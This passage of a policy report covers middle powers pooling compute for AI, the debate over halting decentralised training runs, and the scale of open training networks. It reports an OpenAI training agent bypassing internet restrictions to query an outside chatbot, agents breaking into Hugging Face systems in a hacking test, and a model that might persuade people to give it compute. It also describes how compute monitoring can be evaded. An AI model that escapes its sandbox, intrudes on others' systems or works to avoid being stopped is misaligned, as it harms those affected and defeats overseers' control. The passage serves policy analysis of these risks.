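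These figures are encouraging for a coalition with far fewer chips than the Americans. The United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. If both countries used the same share of their compute for their largest runs, and those runs kept growing 4.4-fold a year, China would train a model of a given size nearly two years after the United States. China's actual lag is much shorter, and even ChinaTalk's estimate of what it would be if China were not following American developers is little more than a year. But a coalition would start without China's experienced developers, so it might not do as well.

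A model a year behind would be good enough for much of what governments and firms want. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that models near the frontier are sufficient for the overwhelming majority of uses, with exceptions in some military fields. Leicht's argument also doesn't address temporary interruptions like the one in June 2026, when access stopped suddenly and later returned. In such cases, an older model under a government's own control could keep essential services running until access returns.

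A downloaded open-weight model could also serve as a fallback, at very little cost, and Brookings recommends keeping such models for that purpose. A joint model would have an advantage if a government did not trust the downloaded one, such as a Chinese model in an electricity grid, or if developers stopped releasing capable models. These needs are real, but they justify a much smaller project than the one whose cost Leicht estimates.

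Members would probably have to keep paying for it. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic do. Elon Musk's xAI, another American developer close to the frontier, is renting its Colossus cluster to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Leicht takes this as a sign that xAI sees no business case in being second-best.

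### Four possible futures

Much of this disagreement is about what AI will be like in a few years. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that the right strategy depends on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", meaning how wide a gap separates the leading models from free or inexpensive ones. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap gives four scenarios, which they call "Chokepoint World", "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". They add that the two variables are not fully independent and that the world may move from one scenario to another.

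In the Chokepoint World scenario, AI progress is fast and the gap between the leading developers and the rest is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, more compute brings dramatic gains, and the United States has the means and the motive to restrict access. Phillips-Robins and colleagues see the beginnings of this in June 2026. They suggest that some middle powers hold a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. Leicht considers much the same future and concludes that only having their own frontier model would be enough to protect middle powers.

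A joint model would be most valuable, and hardest to build, if the gap were large and progress fast. A coalition that needed two years to match today's best systems would still be behind when it finished, and American developers would be using their own unreleased models to speed up their research. If the gap were large but progress slow, the coalition would have a much better chance of catching up, and its model would stay useful for longer. If the gap were small, members could use a cheap alternative, so they would have little reason to build a joint model at any speed of progress unless they distrusted the alternative's supplier.

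The case for a joint model is therefore strongest when the frontier is valuable and exclusive but advances slowly enough for a newcomer to reach it. These conditions are narrow, and no government can yet be sure which future it faces. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments in doubt to keep their options open, gather information and guard against the most dangerous outcomes, but warn that those that wait for complete clarity may act too late. The surveys of grid and fibre capacity that Andersson Lipcsey and Negele propose would provide some of that information.

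### Chips without customers

Sieker objects that Europe's shortage of companies able to use very large clusters is worse than its shortage of clusters. A gigafactory can fill its machines either with an anchor customer, usually a frontier developer that needs huge amounts of compute, or with many smaller clients. By October 2025, developers had trained 36 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP each. American companies trained 28 of them, and Mistral trained Europe's only two. Because Europe has only one such developer, Sieker considers an anchor customer "highly improbable" and recommends offering smaller users software and support along with the chips.

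A pooled run would answer part of this objection, because the governments behind it would be the anchor customer. The chips would be busy during training, but the coalition would still need a developer to train the model and buyers for it afterwards. Leicht proposes a new company, led by a small group of prominent researchers, that would absorb teams from Mistral, Canada's Cohere and others. The company would coordinate the project, and senior officials in each member state would manage its relations with the governments.

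Finding buyers may be harder. Leicht estimates that a new frontier system stays competitive for about three months, after which the developer must pay for its successor. American companies can fund this from their sales. The coalition could order its own agencies to use the joint model and encourage private firms to do the same, but if the model were clearly worse, firms would be accepting lower productivity in exchange for protection. Leicht concedes that this would be "a recipe for disaster" unless the project succeeded.

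### Leverage, access and adoption

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes several strategies that do not require a frontier model. A country can, for example, specialise in something the rest of the industry needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC is the largest contract chipmaker. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider such positions valuable in almost every future, especially those in which AI threatens middle powers most.

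Such a position takes decades to build, and a government can lose it through a single sale. Chatham House regards Google's purchase of the British AI company DeepMind in 2014, for over $500 million, as a major strategic loss to Britain. Brookings also warns that using chip machinery and memory to apply pressure would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Leicht would use the same leverage to keep American chips flowing to the joint project, and admits that the coalition could not then use it to secure access to American models. The coalition therefore has to choose between the two, even if it can afford both.

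Access agreements are cheaper. The United Arab Emirates has used its capital and energy to obtain American models and data centre investment, though Chatham House cautions that a junior partner has few options when the superpower's priorities change. A post by the research organisation Forethought suggests that democracies use America's need for allies against China, offering help in return for continued access to frontier AI and new military technology. The post acknowledges that this bargain would be hard to enforce, since it is unclear what Britain, for example, could do if the United States refused access.

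Events in 2026 support that doubt. Less than two weeks before the June order, Anthropic announced that it would extend access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* also describes an executive order that gives the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release. In a later essay, Leicht sees promise in European industry working with American models. Caffarra (2026) replies in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that tying industry to American developers would lead to "further capture". She also objects to proposals that Europe attract American data centres with subsidies and tax breaks.

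Some advocates value a joint project mainly for its effect on such negotiations. *Digital swing states*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, argues that countries such as India, France and Japan could get better terms by jointly threatening to change suppliers if Washington restricted models or chips. The threat would be credible even before a joint model reached the frontier, if the coalition had working alternatives. Announcing a project would achieve little by itself, because American officials can see from Leicht's estimate what it would cost.

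Any bargaining also depends on the other side considering how its allies will react. Leicht thinks the US government did not seriously consider its allies in June 2026, when it was acting on a domestic cybersecurity concern. If he is right, neither a chokepoint nor a credible joint project would have prevented the interruption, although either might have shortened it.

Adoption, which means using AI throughout the economy, is the least demanding alternative. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* argues that middle powers are well placed for it because they have functioning economies and bureaucracies to transform. A country can start with models already on sale, and the gains do not depend on keeping a coalition together. But adoption also deepens the dependency that Abecassis and colleagues warn about. This makes a fallback more important, though an open-weight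 model would be enough for most uses.

### Pooling for factories and hospitals

Brookings proposes that middle powers pool their resources for AI that controls machinery and physical infrastructure. It argues that cheap Chinese open-weight models have weakened the commercial case for building another general-purpose model, and that American companies are less dominant in factories than in offices. China is strong in factories too, and accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. Brookings therefore suggests that middle powers avoid competing on price and concentrate on hospitals, electricity grids, railways, ports and defence, where buyers may care more about who controls a system, and under which country's law, than about its cost.

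In this plan, the purpose of training on several sites is to keep each firm's data private. Manufacturers hold valuable data about their machines and do not want to hand it to competitors. They could train a shared model without moving that data, much as the American nuclear-weapons laboratories did. This gives each firm a reason to take part even if no site is short of chips.

The plan also deals more directly with the lack of customers. Governments would commit in advance to buying a fixed share of certain systems from members' suppliers, and companies could borrow against those orders. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had capital, responsibility for delivery and binding orders from airlines, with Gaia-X, a European project for shared cloud infrastructure that had little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for. After years of work on standards, Gaia-X had produced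 no competitor to the American cloud companies.

Brookings calls its goal modest but expects the effort to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, which may be little less than Leicht's project. It admits that the most plausible European and national funds could supply only tens of billions. Governments could fill part of the gap with money they already spend on public contracts, although international trade rules limit how far they can favour their own suppliers.

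Brookings suggests starting with Noetra, a Japanese project to develop models for robots and other machines, backed by 44 companies and organisations. Noetra plans to release its first major model around fiscal year 2028 and one for robotics around 2030. Its cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so even this narrower form of independence would depend on American hardware.

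## Views on a training run that no one can halt

The worry about a missing off switch mainly concerns open networks with nobody in charge, because governments that pooled their chips would normally have a coordinator they could order to stop. Kryś and colleagues estimate that start-ups working on decentralised training had already raised about $145 million by 2025. Some researchers think it would be dangerous for these companies to succeed. Others think a model that nobody controls would be safer than one controlled by a single company. Some experts on compute governance doubt that governments would lose control at all.

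### The argument for an off switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has published several proposals for an international ability to halt AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) use "off switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a halt would need. They think the world should eventually use it, because they expect AI that far surpasses people to escape human control and probably cause extinction. But they argue that readers who reject this forecast should still want the infrastructure, since it would also help governments deal with terrorism and other threats.

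Malo Bourgon of MIRI made a similar point to a Canadian parliamentary committee (proceedings on openparliament.ca). He said that building an off switch gives governments the option of imposing strict limits and does not mean shutting down all AI development. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, also treats the off switch as a governance problem in her talk *Building an Off Switch for AI*, and remarks that many people now believe there isn't one.

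Applied to decentralised training, the argument has four steps:

1. Some AI systems may turn out to be so dangerous that someone has to stop their training or use.
2. Stopping a system requires a point of control, such as a data centre, a company or a chip supplier.
3. A fully decentralised run has no such point.
4. No other safeguard would do the same job.

If this is right, a network able to train a sufficiently powerful model would be dangerous even if every participant meant well.

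### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The claim that someone may have to stop an AI system gained support in August and September 2026, when OpenAI twice paused training of its most advanced models. In July, during a test of hacking skill, the company's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately suspended research in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

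OpenAI paused the large training run partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. It also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might be able to attack well-defended computer systems without a person guiding each step. Smaller runs continued under stricter controls. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had assumed the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said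 it would not resume training the model involved. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October.

These events are good evidence that a developer may need to interrupt training because a model has done something its safety plan ruled out. They are much weaker evidence for MIRI's forecast of extinction, since sending questions to a chatbot falls far short of escaping human control.

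They also show that a run is much easier to stop when one organisation owns it. OpenAI needed nobody's permission. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it planned to delay Astra. OpenAI could also absorb the cost. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites expert estimates that the compute for investigating the July break-in alone cost $4 million to $15 million.

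In an open network, thousands of owners might each have to give up earnings, and nobody would have the job of responding to an alarm. Somebody would also have to pay for the monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the monitored models.

The September halt was not quick, even though the run had a single owner. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. Someone halted it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss one of the most serious alerts as a false positive within 30 minutes.

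Both pauses were also voluntary, and OpenAI itself decided when to resume. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled back that promise in February 2026, according to Axios. The kind of off switch MIRI wants would have to work on a developer that wanted to keep training.

### Points of control

MIRI's proposals rely mainly on monitoring chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training. Inspectors would track chips and check how their owners used them. In the July 2026 version, Scher and colleagues say the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but that new development methods could weaken it and the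 political will for it does not yet exist.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), all at MIRI, rate how ready the necessary measures are. They rate tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres "high", meaning that no technological hurdle stands in the way. They rate monitoring or restricting consumer computers "low", because no working prototype exists. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave home computers alone unless highly capable models have already spread or dangerous AI comes to need very little compute. Their plans are therefore least developed for a network of home computers, and would more easily reach a network of data-centre chips, however many owners it had.

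Kryś and colleagues examine the third step in the argument most closely. If one participant in a full peer-to-peer network drops out, the others reorganise and a replacement can get what it needs from its peers. A government that wanted to stop the run would have no obvious party to hold responsible or place to intervene.

Nobody can recall published weights, but Kryś and colleagues do not think this makes them a worse problem than a training run no one can halt. Running an open-weight model at scale takes specialised chips, which are typically in centralised clusters and cost more than most people can afford. Authorities can still act against those clusters. A peer-to-peer network might train and run a model without an operator, which would remove this last point of control.

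Their comparison holds for dangers that require many copies of a model to run at once. It is less reassuring about misuse that needs only one copy, such as getting help to design a weapon. Barnett and colleagues also treat the release of powerful weights as a serious problem, because it is very difficult to prevent their use afterwards. A volunteer network could cause both problems if it trained a model without a coordinator and then let every participant keep a copy.

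The claim that no other safeguard would do the same job is too strong. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls distributed training one of the main ways to train a catastrophically dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters, and it lists several possible responses. Governments could limit the memory or size of clusters that operate without monitoring, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or assign intelligence agencies to find the run. Each has drawbacks. For example, lower size limits would bring more owners under surveillance, and a competent group might disguise its traffic. The better claim is that these substitutes would be slower and more intrusive than ordering one company to stop.

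### Long's case for Protocol Learning

In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Alexander Long (2024) accepts that a decentralised model could be extremely difficult to stop, but still thinks such models would make AI safer overall. He proposes a network whose participants earn part-ownership of a model in proportion to the compute they contribute. Their shares are transferable credentials that give access to the finished model. Long thinks rewards are essential because volunteers alone would never supply enough chips. He cites Bitcoin mining, which by his figures used about 70 times as much power in 2022 as 350,000 H100 chips would.

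Each participant only ever stores part of the model, with spare copies of that part elsewhere in the network, and participants work together to answer users' requests. The design must ensure that reassembling the model outside the network takes more compute than training it again from scratch. Long calls such a model unextractable. The requirement is mainly economic. If someone could copy the finished model into a data centre, they could run it more cheaply there, the credentials would lose their value, and nobody would have had a reason to contribute.

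Long calls the difficulty of stopping such a model the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most significant long-term risk of his proposal. A few people can cut the power to a company's data centres, whereas his model would keep running as long as enough participants remained to hold all its parts. If the model were valuable, participants would lose income by leaving, and others would want to take their places. A model able to influence people might persuade them to supply it with more compute.

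Long writes that all participants would have to withdraw within a short time, but by his own description fewer would be enough. Suppose a model has 100 parts, ten participants hold each part, and participants leave at random. If half leave at once, there is about a 9% chance that every copy of at least one part is lost. If 80% leave at once, such a loss is almost certain. If they leave gradually, those who remain can copy endangered parts to newcomers. A halt therefore requires a large majority, but not everyone, to leave quickly. It lasts only if those who leave do not return with saved copies, and this is a lot to expect because the participants are strangers who earn money by staying.

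Long mentions one way a government could stop such a run in an emergency. Because the network pays for work, it has to check that participants do it. One method is to require a deposit from each participant, recalculate a sample of their work, and destroy the deposit of anyone who submits a false result. A government could join repeatedly, sacrificing many deposits, and submit bad updates until the training failed. The participants could still resume from an earlier checkpoint once the attack was over. The attack would also become less effective as the network's checks improved. If they became cheap and nearly perfect, it would no longer work, and Long concedes that physical measures such as disrupting communications might then be the only option left.

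Long sets several benefits against this risk. A few companies would no longer control systems that shape what students and others believe. Developers would have less reason to race, because they could achieve more by training together. The data and methods would be public, so users could look for flaws that someone had planted or overlooked. Since nobody could take the weights away, many owners would have to agree before anyone could remove a model's safeguards. Smaller countries could contribute compute and own a share of a frontier model instead of depending on models from abroad.

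The last benefit looks more important after the interruption to Anthropic's models in June 2026. Whoever can stop dangerous systems can also cut off safe ones that other countries depend on. MIRI's researchers acknowledge part of this problem. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of harmful "lock-in", such as lasting authoritarian rule, as medium even under their preferred plan. Barnett and colleagues concede that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI.

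Other developers share Long's wish to end the concentration of compute. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes decentralised training as a direct attack on this bottleneck, because networks of smaller participants could then train capable models. The concentration these developers want to end is also what makes compute useful to regulators.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

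Collective ownership would protect people better against harmful changes to a model than against a model that was harmful from the start. The owners can block the removal of a safeguard simply by withholding their agreement, but to stop the model they must act together and quickly, and it keeps running until they do. The largest owners in Long's network would have the most influence and would also lose the most income from a halt.

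Openness would not remove the whole risk of hidden flaws, as Long claims it would. Published data and methods would help outsiders detect deliberate tampering, but no one can predict from them exactly how the finished model will behave. OpenAI had full access to its own training methods and was still surprised in September 2026. An unextractable model might be harder to study than one with open weights, because independent researchers could query it through the network but could not copy it in full to examine how it worked.

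The claim about racing depends on the network having more compute than any company. Even then, Kryś and colleagues point out that large companies can quickly adopt any improvement in decentralised training that helps them. They might use it to link their own data centres and stay ahead. In that case the race would continue, with an additional group of models that nobody could stop.

Long never compares the size of the benefits with that of the risk. Total risk falls, as he claims, only if his network prevents more harm than failed attempts to stop a model would cause. That harm depends on how likely a halt is to be necessary, how often decentralisation would defeat it, and how bad the result would be, and he estimates none of these. Readers who think uncontrollable AI is very unlikely may reasonably accept the trade-off, but those who think it has even a modest chance of causing permanent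 catastrophe need a much stronger argument than he gives.

Long also has a commercial interest in the answer. He wrote the paper at Pluralis Research, a start-up that is developing Protocol Learning and had raised $7.6 million, according to Kryś and colleagues. In Pluralis' *A Third Path*, he calls his decision to pursue the idea "irrational" in hindsight and says he justified it by the significance of the potential benefits. His interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and he deserves credit for naming the main objection to his own product. In the abstract of the workshop version, he also acknowledges that decentralisation gets around centralised governance.

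### A dozen owners

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, think fears of governments losing track of frontier training are overstated. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, a 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, they argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even counting capacity spread over many sites. A government can track these companies' chip purchases wherever they install the chips. Cloud companies already record how much computing power each customer uses and how much data it sends. If they shared these records, a customer would find it hard to hide a training run divided among several of them.

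Building a secret network of data centres would also be difficult. Each site would probably still be large enough to notice. If the sites were small enough to hide, connecting them would take large amounts of fibre-optic cable, and the construction would be visible. The article adds that future models will probably need about ten times as much compute, which would be even harder to gather unnoticed.

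These are strong reasons to think governments can keep track of large companies that train across several sites. They apply less well to a peer-to-peer network, because the article uses "decentralized training" mainly to mean what Kryś and colleagues call distributed training. For training on ordinary computers, the article relies on Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, who considers it almost impossible to train frontier models that way because the internet is too slow and unreliable.

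Google trained a model across four American regions over fairly modest network links. The model was small by frontier standards, but the result suggests that a hidden group would need less new cable than Heim and Pilz assumed.

The organisers of an open network may not try to hide it. Prime Intellect publicised INTELLECT-1, and a network that pays people to join has to advertise. Governments would then know about the run but would need the power to end it. A list of chip owners would help each government give orders to those within its jurisdiction, but participants elsewhere could continue.

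MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a post from April 2026, partly supports Heim and Pilz. It concludes that a group very probably could not keep such an operation secret, but it assumes an international agreement that already restricts AI development. Heim and Pilz likewise describe information sharing that governments could arrange, and in 2025 Kryś and colleagues complained that work on checking customers and monitoring computing jobs was moving too slowly. Governments may therefore be able to keep control but not yet have taken the steps needed to do so.

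The Transformer article recognises reinforcement learning as the main exception, which might let developers do without the large facilities and cables that make monitoring easy. Erdil cautioned that researchers did not understand this kind of training well. Reinforcement learning has since become important enough for OpenAI to centre its August pause on it.

A network could also start with an open-weight model and improve it with reinforcement learning, avoiding the more demanding first stage of training. INTELLECT-2, an early model trained this way, seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, although Kryś and colleagues say decentralisation may not have been the cause. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the field, is more pessimistic than Heim and Pilz about the longer term, warning that if distributed training continues to grow, governments could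 within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically.

### Ball's case for adapting

Dean Ball expects control through compute to fail and wants governments to prepare for that. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, starts with a problem that arises wherever training happens. Computing power gets cheaper every year, so a law with a fixed compute threshold covers more and more small companies. Raising the threshold to spare them also exempts models as capable as those the law once covered, because developers learn to do more with less compute. Ball says that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters when OpenAI launched it in March 2023, and that models with 8 billion matched it on important benchmarks 18 months later.

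Decentralised training gives developers another way to evade the rules. Proposed laws would have required data centres to check the identity of customers who used more than a certain amount of compute. Ball objects that such a requirement shows developers exactly how to evade it. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer can split a 10²⁶ FLOP run equally among four data centres, and none of them has to check the customer's identity. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules.

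Ball was unsure whether developers could divide a training run among data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips, or how far apart the sites could be. The run on Dutch, Finnish and American supercomputers has since shown that separate institutions can train one model together, though that model was small and performed poorly.

Ball's example shows that developers can easily evade a threshold set for each data centre, but not that all control through compute must fail. A law can instead count the compute used in the whole run and require the developer to report it. That would be enough for companies that obey the law, and Ball is not very worried that the leading ones would hide their training. To detect companies that do hide it, governments would need cloud companies to compare records, much as Heim and Pilz suggest.

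Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, takes a harder line than Ball. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, he regards AI compute as "just distributed computing", which governments could control only by controlling distributed computing as a whole, and he considers this unrealistic at best. His objection is stronger against proposals to monitor consumer machines than against tracking the specialised chips that frontier developers still depend on.

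Ball recommends that policymakers assume they do not control AI. He warns that attempts to control it could resemble the "War on Drugs" and push development out of sight. He wants governments to build the institutions, laws and technical skills they will need to maintain order when AI is widely available, and to use AI for this themselves. He gives little detail about these measures. Kryś and colleagues come closer to stating a condition for success. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and defences against its misuse are ready in time.

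Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up, because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. If they are right, Ball's prediction that control will fail is a reason for alarm. But a failed attempt at an off switch could leave governments knowing less about AI development than they do now, if Ball is right about prohibition.

### What would settle the dispute

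If open networks cannot come near the compute that frontier models need, Heim and Pilz will be largely right that governments can concentrate on a few companies. But a network that stays years behind could still eventually train models as capable as those that worry MIRI today. So it also matters how capable a model must be before someone may have to stop it, and whether defences will be ready when open networks reach that level.

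It is also unclear whether these networks will have no one in charge. A founding company may still maintain the software, approve participants or run a server that everyone relies on, in which case a court can give it orders. Reinforcement learning could spread control more widely if it lets useful work move to small sites with many owners. Unextractable models could also affect who has control, because a network cannot control a finished model for long if every participant can copy it, whatever the network's rules.

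The least predictable factor is how participants would behave in an emergency. Long's network could be stopped if enough of them left together, but his paper offers no evidence about how many would leave. A company could start to test this by asking its participants to abandon a harmless model at an agreed hour and counting how many did, although they would give up far less money than in a real emergency.

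## How large a pooled training run can get

The compute in a training run depends on how many chips take part, how fast they are, how much of that speed the run achieves and how long it lasts. Open volunteer networks have so far had very few chips. European governments could in principle draw on many more, but other users already need most of them.

### A thousand times behind the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI reviewed the largest models that independent participants had trained together over the internet, such as INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience. Each training run had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest commercial models, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used about 1,000 times as much, which implies roughly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

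However, the compute used in open runs had increased 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while compute at the frontier was growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued, open networks would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doesn't expect internet connections to prevent this. INTELLECT-1's participants exchanged updates after every 100 local steps and sent each number in 8 bits. If they sent only a quarter of the numbers, in 4 bits each, the same connections could support a model eight times as large. A larger model also needs proportionately more text, so the compute would rise 64-fold. If the chips kept working during the exchanges, the model could double in size, which would quadruple the compute. Together, these changes would raise training compute from INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI cautions that developers have not tested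 many of these techniques at scale or in combination.

Networks that split one model among their participants also benefit from larger models. Doubling the width of the model's layers doubles the data each participant passes on but quadruples the calculations each performs. A slow connection therefore delays training less, relative to the time spent computing, when the model is large.

### Two runs in 2026

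*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that the start-up Covenant AI trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Anyone could join without approval, but each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. At least 70 participants contributed at some point. Each update combined the work of about 17 on average, or roughly 135 chips if each had the minimum.

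The participants computed for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold. Their chips were therefore computing 94.5% of the time, compared with 82.1% for INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size. The team had more trouble finding participants, and had to lengthen its training schedule because too few were taking part to process the planned amount of text in time.

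These figures also suggest that the network was smaller than it had seemed. In each 21-minute round, 17 participants together processed about 200 million tokens, which works out at roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Epoch AI had estimated the network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷, which is 300 times slower than a leading American data centre. By the developers' figures, the network was more than 4,000 times slower.

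Covenant-72B is much better than earlier models trained this way. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, compared with 32.7% for INTELLECT-1 and 24.2% for Consilience, which is no better than guessing. It also scored slightly higher than Meta's LLaMA-2-70B (65.6%), a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text, and K2 (65.5%), a 65-billion-parameter model trained in one place. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6%, below LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3% and K2's 82.9%. Its chat version scored higher than K2's on competition mathematics (26.3% against 19.1%) but lower on school mathematics (63.9% against 79.0%).

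Lidin and colleagues suspect that differences in training data and methods, rather than decentralisation, explain the lower scores. They may be right, but the same differences could also explain the higher scores. The comparison shows that an open network can train a working model of this size, but not how much quality the model lost by being trained over the internet. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, describes the result as a model users would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024 but might find a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

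Pluralis, the start-up behind Protocol Learning, tried much weaker hardware. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that its network trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The run used about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, half as much as INTELLECT-1. Most participants had graphics cards sold for gaming or professional workstations. Over the whole run, 330 outside machines took part, and about 60 worked at any one time alongside 44 of Pluralis's own. Each machine held one of seven consecutive sections of the model, and Pluralis ran the first and last sections entirely on its own machines.

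Together, these machines had a theoretical speed equal to about 40 H100s. They achieved 24.2% of that speed and, for each unit of theoretical speed, processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster. The model's training loss, a measure of its prediction error, was slightly higher than that of a comparison model trained in one place. That comparison covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 training steps, and both models used the same techniques for reducing traffic. It therefore measures the effect of using scattered and unreliable machines, but not of the traffic-reducing techniques that made it possible to use them.

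Pluralis admitted 208 of 612 would-be contributors, counted by internet address, mainly because it allowed only 60 to take part at once. The demand suggests that many owners of ordinary graphics cards are willing to join a pooled run, though one with 60,000 places would be harder to fill.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Who supplied the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
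| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Open to anyone with suitable data-centre chips |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | Pluralis and anyone with a suitable graphics card |
| Marin 535B (in progress) | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | A charitable foundation |

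Neither of the new runs continued the earlier growth. If the record kept growing 20-fold a year, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, but Covenant-72B falls within the range that runs had already reached in 2025. A single donor can easily supply more computing power than Covenant-72B used. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces a run by Marin, an open research project, on computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. Only 23 billion of the model's parameters are active for any one token, so training it should take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still five times Covenant-72B's total.

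### How many chips an open network could attract

Long claims that networks with the right incentives could gather orders of magnitude more compute than any single organisation. Enough chips exist in principle. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide in late 2025, and the largest data centres each had less than 2% of them. Many of the rest may be idle for long periods, but nobody knows how many their owners would lend. Epoch AI therefore looks at two earlier networks that persuaded many people to contribute.

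Folding@home pools volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move, for medical research. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. A training run at that speed would reach about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4 and Llama 3, which were a generation behind the frontier in 2025.

The other is Bitcoin, whose participants earn money and have bought about $30 billion of equipment and infrastructure. Epoch AI estimates that the same investment in AI would pay for a site of about one gigawatt that could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would have been enough for a frontier model in 2025.

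Long also uses Bitcoin as a precedent, but he compares electricity use, which makes the potential look much greater. On Epoch AI's figures, mining equipment costs about $2 million per megawatt and an AI data centre about $30 million. The money that paid for 14 gigawatts of Bitcoin mining would therefore buy only about one gigawatt of AI computing. Investors would also need a reason to spend it. The start-ups working on decentralised training had raised about $145 million by 2025, less than a two-hundredth of what Bitcoin's equipment cost.

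Epoch AI concludes that open networks could grow enough to train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as in 2025, and that the current rate of growth could last three to six years. Its own figures imply a shorter period. At the current rate of 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes about 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase takes just under three years. Three to six years would fit growth of fourfold a year, which is how fast the networks were gaining on the frontier.

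The difference strengthens Epoch AI's main conclusion, that open networks will not catch up with the frontier this decade. If they grew 20-fold a year, they would reach even the Bitcoin-scale limit by late 2028. By then the frontier, growing fivefold a year, would be at about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 40 times that limit. But the networks could still train increasingly capable models, because chips and training methods keep improving. Epoch AI expects them not to trail very far behind.

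### The cost of adding more copies

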